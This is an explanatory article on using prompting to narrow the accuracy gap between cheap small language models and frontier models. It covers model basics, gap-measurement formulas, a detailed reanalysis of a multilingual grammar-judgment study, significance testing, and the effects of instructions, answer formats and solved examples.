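# Closing the Gap Between Small and Frontier Language Models with Cheap Prompting

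## What separates small models from frontier models, and what a prompt can change

Cheap prompting means raising an inexpensive language model's accuracy by changing the text it receives, and sometimes the software around it, without changing the model itself. People use it to save money. In the comparison table on Anthropic's developer page *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, costs a hundred times as much as Haiku 5.5 for the same amount of text. The cheaper model also makes more mistakes, so how much of the saving a user can keep depends on the accuracy gap (the expensive model's accuracy minus the cheap model's on the same test) and on how far better prompting can narrow it.

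### Models, parameters and tokens

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is to follow. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Different models split text into tokens differently. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's hands-on review, one long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens with Haiku 5.5 as with its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

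A language model calculates its output using parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. These numbers stay fixed after training and determine what the model can recall or do unaided. The prompt is the text a user or an application supplies before the model starts writing, such as a question, instructions, documents or solved examples. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can work with at once.

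A larger model costs more per token because each token passes through more parameters. Each parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to produce a token, and one with 400 billion needs about 800 billion. Larger models also need more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model fills 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, while the larger one fills 800 gigabytes, which its operator has to spread over ten or more data-center chips.

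A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than a model of the same size that uses all of them. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. The amount of computation it needs is closer to that of a mid-sized model, though its operator still needs memory for the full trillion.

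### What counts as small in late 2026

For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, "small" usually means fewer than about 40 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer or in some cases a phone. Google's Gemma, IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen families all include models under 10 billion, and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 goes down to 135 million. Developers shrink these models further through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. The boundary of "small" is loose. In its *Models* catalog, OpenAI calls its downloadable gpt-oss-20b "medium-sized" and notes that gpt-oss-120b, which is six times larger, still fits on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center chip.

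Companies that sell online access to their models seldom publish parameter counts. Anthropic's specifications for Haiku 5.5, for example, list its price, speed and context window but not its parameter count. So in a commercial family, a small model is one of the cheapest, and the maker's description is the best guide to its intended use.

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. Its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, calls it the "cheapest, fastest, and most capable small model we've ever released" and recommends it for summarizing, classifying and routing requests in bulk. Anthropic also suggests having a larger model plan a job and hand the simpler pieces to Haiku. OpenAI's counterpart, GPT-6 Luna, was released on September 22. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, labels Luna "fastest and most cost-effective" and recommends it for focused, high-volume tasks. Franzen (2026), in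 *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that Luna improves on its predecessor in benchmarks but remains less powerful than the flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

Tier names change often, which makes older research harder to place. Luna is roughly what OpenAI used to call "nano", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the page for the previous version. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* still recommended nano for classification, data extraction, ranking and the simpler parts of coding jobs. Google's low-priced line is Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) introduced that model as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the Gemini 3 series, and Doshi (2026) announced a 3.5 version in July in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Google also advertises a newer model as fast and cost-efficient, but Kavukcuoglu (2026), in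 *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, calls it a "daily driver" for agents, which suggests a general-purpose model more than a bottom tier.

Frontier models, at the other end, are the most capable models available at a given time and usually the most expensive to run. One example is Astra, which OpenAI told reporters came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

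What counts as a small or frontier model changes over time. In October 2025, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that its new small model coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which had been state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost. Any figure for the accuracy gap therefore applies to one pair of models at one date, and a finding about "small models" from 2022 describes much weaker systems than those on sale now.

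### Where the extra mistakes come from

According to Anthropic's comparison table, its small model, Haiku 5.5, and its larger model, Fable 5.1, both have a one-million-token context window and training data that runs to June 2026. Differences in context length or the recency of training data therefore can't explain the gap between them.

Four other weaknesses account for most of the difference, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose an insurer wants a model to turn each claim letter into a database record with four fields: the policy number, the date of the damage, the type of damage in the insurer's own vocabulary, and whether the customer reported it within 30 days. One letter describes a pipe that burst on March 3 and a phone call to the insurer on April 6. The customer forgot to include a policy number.

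A small model may lack knowledge that the task requires. British insurers file burst pipes under "escape of water", and a model that hasn't learned the phrase will choose the wrong category. A small model has fewer parameters in which to store rarely mentioned facts, so it may retain less than a large model trained on the same documents.

A small model may reason badly. March 3 to April 6 is 34 days, so the report came late, but to work that out the model has to count days across the end of a month and then compare the total with the time allowed. It can make a mistake at either step, and errors accumulate over longer chains.

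A small model may follow instructions poorly. For example, an insurer might tell the model to write "unknown" when a letter has no policy number, and the model might make up a plausible number anyway. This becomes more likely as the prompt gets more rules or the rules conflict.

A small model may also give the right answer in the wrong format. If it opens with "Here is the record you asked for", the database software may reject the whole reply, and a strict test would mark the answer wrong. Larger models have this problem too, and Anthropic's prompting advice covers unwanted opening sentences for its models in general.

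A score alone does not show which weakness caused an error. The insurer can find out by changing one thing at a time. If the model chooses the right category once the prompt defines "escape of water", it lacked the definition. If it still chooses the wrong one, the problem is how it uses the definition, and adding more facts is unlikely to help.

### Why a prompt can help when the weights stay fixed

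Write θ for the model's parameters, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability that the model gives a particular answer is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Prompting leaves θ alone and changes x. Since x appears in every factor, a few added words can alter the whole answer.

Prompts affect a model's output partly through a mechanism called attention. At each step the model computes a weight for every earlier token and draws more information from the tokens with high weights. A definition in the prompt therefore gives later steps information that the parameters did not supply. Position and emphasis also matter. For long documents, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking the model to copy out the relevant passages before it starts the task, which puts them right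 next to the answer. The guide's advice to explain the reason for a rule has a similar basis. Its example is a ban on ellipses, which works better with the explanation that a speech program will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them.

A prompt can also change how much the model computes. The model does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so if it has to answer the 30-day question with only "yes" or "no", it makes a single pass through its parameters. If it first writes that 28 days of March remain after the 3rd, that April adds 6, and that the total is 34, it makes dozens of passes, and each step can use the results already written.

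Many models now have an effort setting that adjusts how much computation they use. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw, in code, a pelican riding a bicycle at each of five effort levels. The lowest took 7 seconds and, judging by its cost, about 1,900 tokens. The highest took more than five minutes and nearly 68,000 tokens. The bicycle's frame came out well at every level except the lowest. One drawing per level is only anecdotal evidence, but Willison deliberately varied only the amount of computation, keeping the weights and prompt the same.

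Both routes matter because a model can have an ability that it does not reliably use. The usual explanation is that training text includes both careful and careless work, and the model learns to continue either. A bare question may bring out the kind of reply a hurried writer would give. This view is supported by how much trivial changes to a prompt can affect results. In some experiments, reordering the solved examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by more than 40 percent, and changes of layout alone have moved scores by as much as 76 points. The parameters were identical in the good and bad runs, so a missing ability cannot explain the bad ones.

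That sensitivity also means that a prompt may do well because its wording happens to suit one model. Anthropic tells developers to retest any technique it has measured on a particular model before they apply it to another.

### Prompting, scaffolding and retraining

Strictly speaking, prompting changes only the text that enters the model. Scaffolding adds software around the model: a calculator or search engine that the model can call, code that checks each answer and prompts the model again when the check fails, or a program that collects several answers and compares them. Many papers call this software a harness. Retraining changes the model's weights. Its most common form is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on examples of one task. When a stronger model writes those examples, the method is called distillation.

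The same examples can be used for prompting or fine-tuning. If the insurer pastes twenty solved claims into the prompt, they influence only that reply, and the insurer must send and pay for them again with the next letter. Fine-tuning the model on those claims changes its weights, which affects every later reply, including those unrelated to insurance.

Some techniques are close to the boundary between prompting and other methods. Telling a model to reply in a set format is prompting, but using the "structured outputs" feature from Anthropic and OpenAI, which forces the reply to fit a fixed schema, is scaffolding. "Soft prompts" leave the model's weights fixed but replace words with strings of numbers tuned by training. This requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only use a model through a company's service generally can't do it themselves.

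Effort settings can alter a model's answer considerably, even though they change neither the prompt nor the weights. Anyone comparing two prompts should hold the setting constant to avoid mistaking the effect of extra computation for the effect of better wording. OpenAI also advises developers to keep the setting constant when comparing an old model with its replacement.

### From few-shot prompting to reasoning models

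Until 2020, adapting a language model to a new task normally meant fine-tuning it. That year OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and showed that it could often pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. For example, such a model continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". Few-shot prompting worked better with larger models.

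In 2022, researchers at Google Brain prompted models with examples that showed the working as well as the answer, and the models then wrote out their own working on new problems. With this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM matched models fine-tuned for the same tasks in several cases. Researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt could produce similar reasoning without any examples.

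Chain-of-thought prompting mainly helped large models. The Google Brain team found that models below roughly 100 billion parameters tended to write fluent but wrong reasoning, and that their accuracy hardly improved or even fell. The technique therefore widened the gap between small and large models.

Training has since changed that. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. One way to train such a model is to have it attempt many problems, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train it on the rest. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, distillation, or training weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones, became a standard way to teach small models to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released the same month,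 scored higher than the full-sized o1 on a hard high-school mathematics competition, at about a twelfth of the cost.

The small commercial models of late 2026 build on this work. GPT-6 Luna can reason before it answers, and developers can turn this off. Haiku 5.5 reasons by default and adjusts the amount to the question, and Willison found no way to disable it. A developer who adds "think step by step" to a Haiku prompt is therefore mostly asking for something the model already does. The instruction can still help with Luna when its reasoning is turned off.

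## Measuring the gap, with a worked example from grammar judgments

To measure how much of the accuracy gap a new prompt closes, a tester needs at least four scores: one for each of the small and large models with the old prompt, and one for each with the new prompt. Testing only the small model can show that the prompt helped, but the large model might have gained just as much from it.

### Running the test

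The tester first defines the task, including how to score a partly correct answer. The insurer from the previous section, for example, has to decide whether a record with three correct fields out of four counts as wrong or as three-quarters right. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of how much AI agents gain from written procedures, gains across models ranged from 5.1 to 7.4 points under loose scoring and from 5.8 to 19.2 under strict scoring, with the already strongest models gaining the most under the strict rule. The same procedures would therefore appear to widen the gap under strict scoring but leave it roughly unchanged under loose scoring.

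Next, the tester sets aside a held-out test set, made up of items that the prompt writer never sees. A prompt that is repeatedly revised against the same fifty letters will end up suited to those letters in particular. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used three separate sets for their automatic prompt search: training examples to build prompts, validation examples to choose between them, and test items for the final score.

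Using the same scores to decide when to apply a method and to measure its benefit can show a gain that isn't real. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalyzed 8,769 public runs from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents with and without written procedures. They tested a rule that withholds the procedures wherever the agent already scores well without them. On the recorded scores, the rule seemed to add 1.7 to 2.8 points. But it still seemed to add 3.5 to 6.1 points after they shuffled the "with" and "without" labels, which erased any real effect of the procedures. With at most three runs per condition, some scores were high by chance, and the rule kept those scores. On held-out runs, it brought no significant improvement.

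The tester then runs both models on the same items under each prompt, keeping the effort setting constant, and records the result for every item as well as the total. If the items are multiple choice, the order of the options has to vary too. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) asked 19 models which of two sentences was correct Ukrainian, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten models chose the same position, A or B, on more than 95 percent of pairs, whichever sentence was there. One model had the third-highest accuracy even though it chose the same sentence both times on fewer than one pair in five.

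### Accuracy gap, share closed and normalized gain

Write S₀ and L₀ for the small and large models' accuracy with the old prompt, and S₁ and L₁ for their accuracy with the new one, all in percent. Then:

accuracy gap before = L₀ − S₀

accuracy gap after = L₁ − S₁

share of the gap closed = 1 − (L₁ − S₁) / (L₀ − S₀)

Suppose the insurer's small model fills in 80 percent of records correctly and its large model 92 percent. A glossary of insurance terms raises these figures to 88 and 94 percent. The gap falls from 12 points to 6, so the glossary has closed half of it.

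A different measure looks at one model at a time. Headroom is the share of items a model gets wrong before any help, 100 − S₀, and normalized gain is the part of that headroom the new prompt recovers:

normalized gain = (S₁ − S₀) / (100 − S₀)

The insurer's small model had 20 points of headroom and gained 8, a normalized gain of 40 percent. The large model gained 2 of a possible 8, or 25 percent. *SkillsBench* uses the same measure, which comes from a 1998 paper by the physicist Richard Hake. It compares models with different starting scores more fairly, since a rise from 90 to 95 removes half of a model's errors while a rise from 40 to 45 removes a twelfth. The measure becomes erratic when little headroom is left, because the divisor is very small, and it is undefined for a model that already scores 100.

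### Three comparisons that give different answers

The formula above compares the two models when both get the new prompt. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether the prompt helps small models in particular.

If the insurer already uses the large model with a plain prompt, it may want to know what it would lose by switching to the small model with the glossary. This substitution comparison, S₁ against L₀, shows a loss of 4 points. It's a reasonable basis for a purchase but a poor one for ranking models, because only the small model gets the glossary. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this problem for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the rankings meaningfully.

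The remaining option is to find the best available prompt for each model separately and compare the results. This costs the most to run but comes closest to comparing the models themselves.

In one case from Aali and colleagues, the gap between two models depended heavily on the prompts used. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B scored 44.9 percent with a plain prompt, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, about 18 times its size, scored 64.7. A prompt optimizer (a program that tests and revises prompts) raised Qwen's score to 68.6 but lowered Llama's to 56.5. With both models prompted the same way, the small model thus went from 20 points behind to 12 ahead. But Llama's best score with any of the prompts was 68.5, almost the same as Qwen's best. Taking the highest of several test scores slightly overstates every model's performance, which a tester can avoid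 by using the validation examples to choose each model's prompt.

Better prompts don't always narrow the gap between models. In the same study, the average gap between the top two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 6 points to 3 when each had its best prompt, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

### The grammar study

*Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested enough combinations of model and prompt to allow all three comparisons. Models had to pick the more acceptable sentence from a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. One pair was "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The first is correct because "ever" needs a word like "only" that governs the whole statement, and in the second sentence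 "only" applies just to Danielle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned through this pair step by step and chose the wrong sentence. It began by paraphrasing both sentences, and the paraphrases lost the grammatical difference.

The researchers suspected that models can often state a rule that they fail to apply. They therefore had a large model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1, explain the relevant rule in about 250 words, and pasted the explanation into the prompt of the model that judges the pairs. They gave the large model the name of the rule and a few sample pairs, but told it to leave full example sentences out of the explanation. Explanations written for expert linguists did 1.9 points worse on average than those written for beginners, so the researchers used the beginner versions from then on.

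The large models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small ones were GPT-3.5, a Claude Haiku and a Llama model. The researchers call the Haiku version 3.5, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. All five models are now old, and unlike Haiku 5.5, none was trained to reason before answering. The figures are useful as a worked example, but they are weak evidence of the size of the gap in late 2026.

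The test items came from published collections of minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. Each model judged every pair three times, once with the correct sentence first, once with it second, and once in random order. The three results were averaged, so a model that always answered "A" would score about 50 percent, the same as guessing. But the average doesn't show how a model reached its score. A model that chose the correct sentence in half the pairs, whatever the order, and answered "A" to the rest would score 75 percent, which is what the small models averaged with a plain question.

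The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three languages, and gaps in percentage points.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap | English gap | Chinese gap | Russian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 75.0 | 88.0 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 76.2 | 90.7 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| Explanation | 84.8 | 95.2 | 10.4 | 17.4 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
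| Explanation and chain-of-thought | 90.4 | 96.2 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

When small and large models got the same prompts, adding the explanation and chain-of-thought prompting cut the gap between them from 13.0 points to 5.8, a reduction that Scheinberg and colleagues put at 56 percent. In the substitution comparison, small models with both scored 90.4, while large models given a plain question scored 88.0. That 2.4-point lead is an average across three languages. The small models led by 5.6 points in English and 4.7 in Chinese but trailed by 3.2 in Russian.

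Chain-of-thought prompting on its own widened the average gap to 14.5 points, mostly because of Chinese. One Chinese rule forbids combining *haishi*, which marks a choice between alternatives, with the question particle *ma*. The small models did worse than guessing on these pairs when asked a plain question, and chain-of-thought lowered their scores further. GPT-3.5 fell from 18.7 to 16.7 percent, Haiku from 46.0 to 31.3, and Llama from 40.7 to 8.5. With the explanation, all three scored above 99 percent.

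That one rule strongly affects the Chinese results because it makes up one of six equally weighted categories, although it covers only 50 pairs. GPT-3.5's Chinese average rose by 15.4 points with Sonnet's explanations, and about 13.5 of those points came from the *haishi* rule. But its accuracy fell by 15 points on question-word placement and by 8 on classifiers, the counting words that Chinese nouns require. An average gain can hide losses like these, so a tester should check the results for each category before adopting a prompt.

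In English, the explanation alone widened the gap from 12.9 points to 17.4, because the large models gained 12 points and the small ones less than 8. Also asking for reasoning then added 11 points for the small models and 3 for the large. It seems the large models could usually apply a rule immediately after reading it, while the small models had to work through it in writing.

The gap also depended on which model wrote the explanation. The English figures in the table use o1's explanations, which suited the large models better than the small ones. Two small models, GPT-3.5 and Haiku, have separate results for Sonnet's and o1's explanations. Their English gap to the large models was 14 points with a plain question, 16 with Sonnet's explanations and 21 with o1's.

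### What the controls and the solved examples add

The benefit came from what the explanation said about the rule, not from a longer prompt making the model more careful. Scheinberg and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o an explanation of an English construction that appeared nowhere in the test. With this irrelevant explanation, GPT-3.5 scored 64.1 percent in English, compared with 67.9 percent for the plain question and 72.5 percent with the right explanation. GPT-4o scored 75.8 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for the plain question and about 90 percent with the right explanation.

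In another condition, the models received all the English explanations at once and had to find the relevant one. GPT-3.5 scored 61.3 and GPT-4o 77.8, no better than with a plain question. This limits how far the main result applies to ordinary use. The collections label each pair with the rule it tests, so the researchers could always supply the right explanation. Someone checking unlabeled sentences would need another way to pick it, and these results suggest that giving the model every explanation and letting it choose doesn't work.

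The researchers also tried few-shot prompting, giving the models three solved pairs instead of an explanation. They didn't treat it as a strictly comparable baseline, because a model can match surface patterns in the examples without applying the rule. They report that the explanation beat the three examples by 12.1 points for Haiku and 13.1 for GPT-3.5, averaged over the languages. But the explanation scores in this comparison match the English and Chinese results for explanation plus chain-of-thought, so some of the lead may come from the reasoning. With the explanation alone, Haiku scored at most 70.6 percent in English, below the 73.6 it reached with three examples.

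The large models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, got their best English scores in the study with examples, reaching 97.3 and 94.5 percent. When each model uses its best English prompt, the large models average 95.9 and the small models 84.5. That gap of 11.4 points is only slightly smaller than the plain gap of 12.9, even though the like-for-like gap fell to 9.4. In Chinese and Russian, examples gave the large models no real advantage over the explanation.

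### Testing whether a difference is real

A few points of difference may be luck in the choice of items. Running both conditions on the same items helps, because the tester can ignore the items on which they agree. McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong answers. Let b be the number of items that only the first condition gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. In the form that Babarytskyi and colleagues use, the statistic is:

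χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the two conditions were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose a new prompt fixes 70 of the insurer's 1,000 test letters and breaks 40. The gain is 3 points and χ² is 7.6, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the prompt instead fixes 230 letters and breaks 200, the gain is still 3 points, but χ² is only 2.0 and chance could easily explain the result. Someone who kept only the two totals could not tell these cases apart.

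For scores that allow partial credit, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the two conditions on each item and averaging those differences. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move that average, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

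The same method can test whether the gap itself has changed. A significant gain for the small model doesn't settle that, since the large model may have gained as much. For each item, the tester computes

D = (L₁ − S₁) − (L₀ − S₀)

with each term now standing for one model's score on that item. The average of D is the change in the gap, and its standard error follows as before. For the share of the gap closed, which is a ratio, it's easier to resample: draw items at random with replacement, recalculate the share, and repeat a few thousand times to see how much it varies. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), another benchmark of written procedures, does this for its gains and uses the same resampled tasks in every condition to keep the comparison paired.

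These calculations assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times larger on one reading-comprehension test. The grammar study also has related items. Its English part has about 1,000 pairs but covers only 20 narrow types of rule, with one explanation per type from each author. A poor explanation affects all 50 pairs of its type, so for judging explanations the sample is closer to 20 than to 1,000. Scheinberg and colleagues report their gaps without error bars, and a 2.4-point lead that reverses in one language is weak evidence that the prompted small models were better overall.

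Testers who try many prompts will also find some that score better by luck. Two models with four prompts each make eight conditions and 28 pairs, and at the 5 percent level one or two of those pairs would look different by chance alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

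### When the large model is close to 100 percent

A gap can shrink because the large model's score is already too high to rise much. In the Russian part of the grammar study, the large models scored 95.0 percent with a plain question. The small models reached 91.8 percent with full help, so even perfect large models would have led by only 8.2 points, down from 13.4.

The overall result shows the same effect. If a prompt removes the same fraction g of every model's errors, the new gap is (1 − g) times the old one. Explanation and reasoning together gave the small models a normalized gain of 62 percent. Had the large models gained at the same rate, the gap would have fallen from 13.0 points to 5.0. It fell to 5.8. The gap therefore more than halved without the prompt removing a larger share of the small models' errors than of the large models'. Relative to the large models, the small models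 ended up slightly further behind, going from 2.1 times as many errors with a plain question (25.0 percent against 12.0) to 2.5 times as many with full help (9.6 against 3.8).

Which group had the higher normalized gain depends on how one averages. The large models' gain is 68 percent when calculated from the overall scores, ahead of the small models' 62 percent. It is 60 percent when calculated for each language and then averaged, just behind the small models. The order changes because of Russian, where the large models had only 5 points of headroom and recovered 1.3 of them. The safest conclusion is that the prompt removed a similar proportion of errors from both groups. That may be all that matters to a user, since the small models' error rate fell from one in four to about one in ten.

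Scores near the top are also less trustworthy, because mistakes in the answer key make up more of the remaining errors. Two native speakers checked 368 of the Ukrainian pairs for Babarytskyi and colleagues, and both rejected the official answer on four of them. That is 1.1 percent of the pairs, which would be more than half the errors of a model that scored 98 percent. *KAIO* (2025) responds to this problem with a collection of hard Korean questions, and argues that differences between models above 90 percent are probably due more to flaws in the data than to ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are no longer statistically distinguishable.

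Harder items leave more room for scores to improve, but the way a tester picks them can bias the test. Scheinberg and colleagues first ran GPT-4o on the full collections, found it nearly perfect on many rules, and kept categories where it scored below 90 percent in English or 96 percent in Russian. On the full English collection, GPT-4o had averaged 91.2 percent and GPT-3.5 84.0. On the selected part, they scored 78.0 and 67.9 with a plain question. This selection gave the explanations room to raise scores, but it also built the test around GPT-4o's weak points. The 2.4-point lead of the prompted small models over the large models given a plain question therefore applies to those weak points, not to grammar in general. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing hard items with a model that isn't part of the comparison, or by having people rate the items' difficulty before any model sees them.

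## Instructions, examples, reasoning steps and repeated sampling

In the grammar study, a stronger model wrote the explanations. People who have only the small model can still give it clearer instructions, set the format of its answers, add solved examples, ask for written reasoning, repeat the prompt, or sample several answers and choose among them. Clearer instructions add almost no computation, while generating five samples takes about five times as much as generating one.

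### A clear task statement

A better task statement helps when the old one left out something the model needed. The insurer should name the four fields it wants, list its categories of damage and say what to write when a letter has no policy number. Large models often infer such rules correctly, so spelling them out tends to help small models more.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 24.3 to 83.8 percent by changing only the prompt. The result covers a single puzzle, N-queens, in which the player places N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. Each test item gave the positions of all the queens but one, and the model had to name the column of the last. The minimal prompt told it to "place the final queen" without stating the rules. The full prompt stated the rules, laid out a procedure for checking a column against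 every queen on the board, fixed the answer format and showed worked examples. The researchers also removed one part of the full prompt at a time, with these results in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 24.3 | 45.2 | 57.8 |
| Full prompt | 83.8 | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| Full, without the checking procedure | 58.9 | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| Full, without the rules | 65.4 | 85.2 | 91.8 |
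| Full, without the worked examples | 72.1 | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| Full, without the answer format | 79.2 | 92.1 | 95.7 |

Every part mattered more to the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, than to the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B's losses from removing each of the four parts add up to 59.6 points, almost exactly its total gain of 59.5, so each part seems to have contributed something the others could not. GPT-OSS-120B's losses add up to only 15.7 points out of a gain of 38.6, apparently because it could infer much of a missing part from the others.

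The minimal prompt was a very weak baseline, though, and the task is easier than it looks. The queens already on the board occupy every column but one, so the model only has to find the missing number. If a four-by-four board has queens in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last one goes in column 3, with no need to check diagonals. Random guessing would succeed about 14 percent of the time across the board sizes tested, and Qwen3-8B with the minimal prompt scored only ten points higher.

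Much of that failure probably came from the prompt. Replies to it took a third of a second on average, which leaves little time for written reasoning. Among the smaller models, replies that the scoring program could not read reached 35 percent, apparently as a share of errors. The worked examples may also have given away some answers, since they included a four-by-four board, a puzzle with only two solutions. The 59.5-point jump therefore shows how much a bad prompt can lower scores, and a user who starts with a decent prompt should expect a much smaller gain.

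The full prompt cut the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B from 33.5 points to 12.6, but GPT-OSS-120B had the higher normalized gain, achieving 91 percent of its possible improvement against 79 percent for Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit disproportionately because Qwen3-8B's score rose by 245 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's by 67 percent. Those percentages divide each gain by the starting score, which favors the model that starts lower. With the full prompt, the gap also grew with difficulty, from 4 points on the smallest boards to 19 on the largest.

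Telling a model that it is an expert is a poor substitute for this kind of detail. A study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reported by the university's news site, Penn Today, found little value in casting a model as a "math teacher" or "tax expert", although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all encourage users to assign roles. The insurer would do better to use the space to define "escape of water".

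### A fixed answer format

A format instruction tells the model where to put its answer so that software can find it, and it can greatly change the measured score. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B one solved example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and then a new problem. When a program searched the replies for a number after four hash marks, as in the example, the model scored 3.0 percent. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final number, it scored 86.9 percent with the same prompt.

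An explicit format instruction raised the program's figure from 3.0 to 83.3 percent, but asking for the final number then gave 83.4 percent, 3.5 points less than before. Qwen seems to have solved slightly fewer problems when it also had to follow a format. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.6 points. If the insurer's model makes more mistakes when it has to fill in a record straight away, the insurer can let it answer freely and then ask for the record in a second call.

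Small models usually gain more from format instructions because they break the format more often. In the N-queens test, removing the format rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.6 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.7. The insurer benefits from such a gain, but a researcher comparing the models' reasoning should exclude it, because the model may have reached the right answer without the instructions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of Wharton's Prompting Science reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes in prompting and scoring can dramatically change the same model's results.

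Instructions may not be enough for the smallest models. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) tested models of around a billion parameters on answering questions from retrieved documents. It reports widespread failures to follow basic formats, even after extensive work on the prompts. Some models listed every answer option instead of choosing one, which can inflate a score if the scorer only checks that the reply contains the right option. One returned its own instructions as the answer. Llama 3.2 1B reasoned on one test only when given long, heavily formatted instructions, but instructions of that length made other models repeat the source text.

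### Solved examples

Solved examples show the model what a finished answer looks like. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that models can learn the layout and the range of possible answers from them even when some of the answers are wrong. Examples help most when the task has an unusual procedure or conventions that are hard to describe. In the N-queens test, removing them lowered the smallest model's score by 11.7 points and the largest model's by 2.3.

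Examples can also make a model worse. Pushkin and colleagues compared prompts containing examples from GSM8K's training set with prompts containing only the problem. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8 percent without examples and at most 74.2 with them. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88.6 to at most 87.6, and to about 83 in most of the versions that included a format instruction. Llama 3.1 8B, which had less training in reasoning, rose from 67.3 to as much as 80.3. All three models are about the same size, so their training must explain the difference. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples interferes with a model that already reasons well.

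Letting the model write its own examples avoids most of that problem. The researchers had each model solve the training problems and used the solutions that reached the right answer as examples. Qwen then scored up to 91.6 percent and Llama up to 84.4 percent, both slightly better than with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and no examples. Mathstral still did best without examples. The method needs only a set of problems with known answers, which the insurer has in its old claims.

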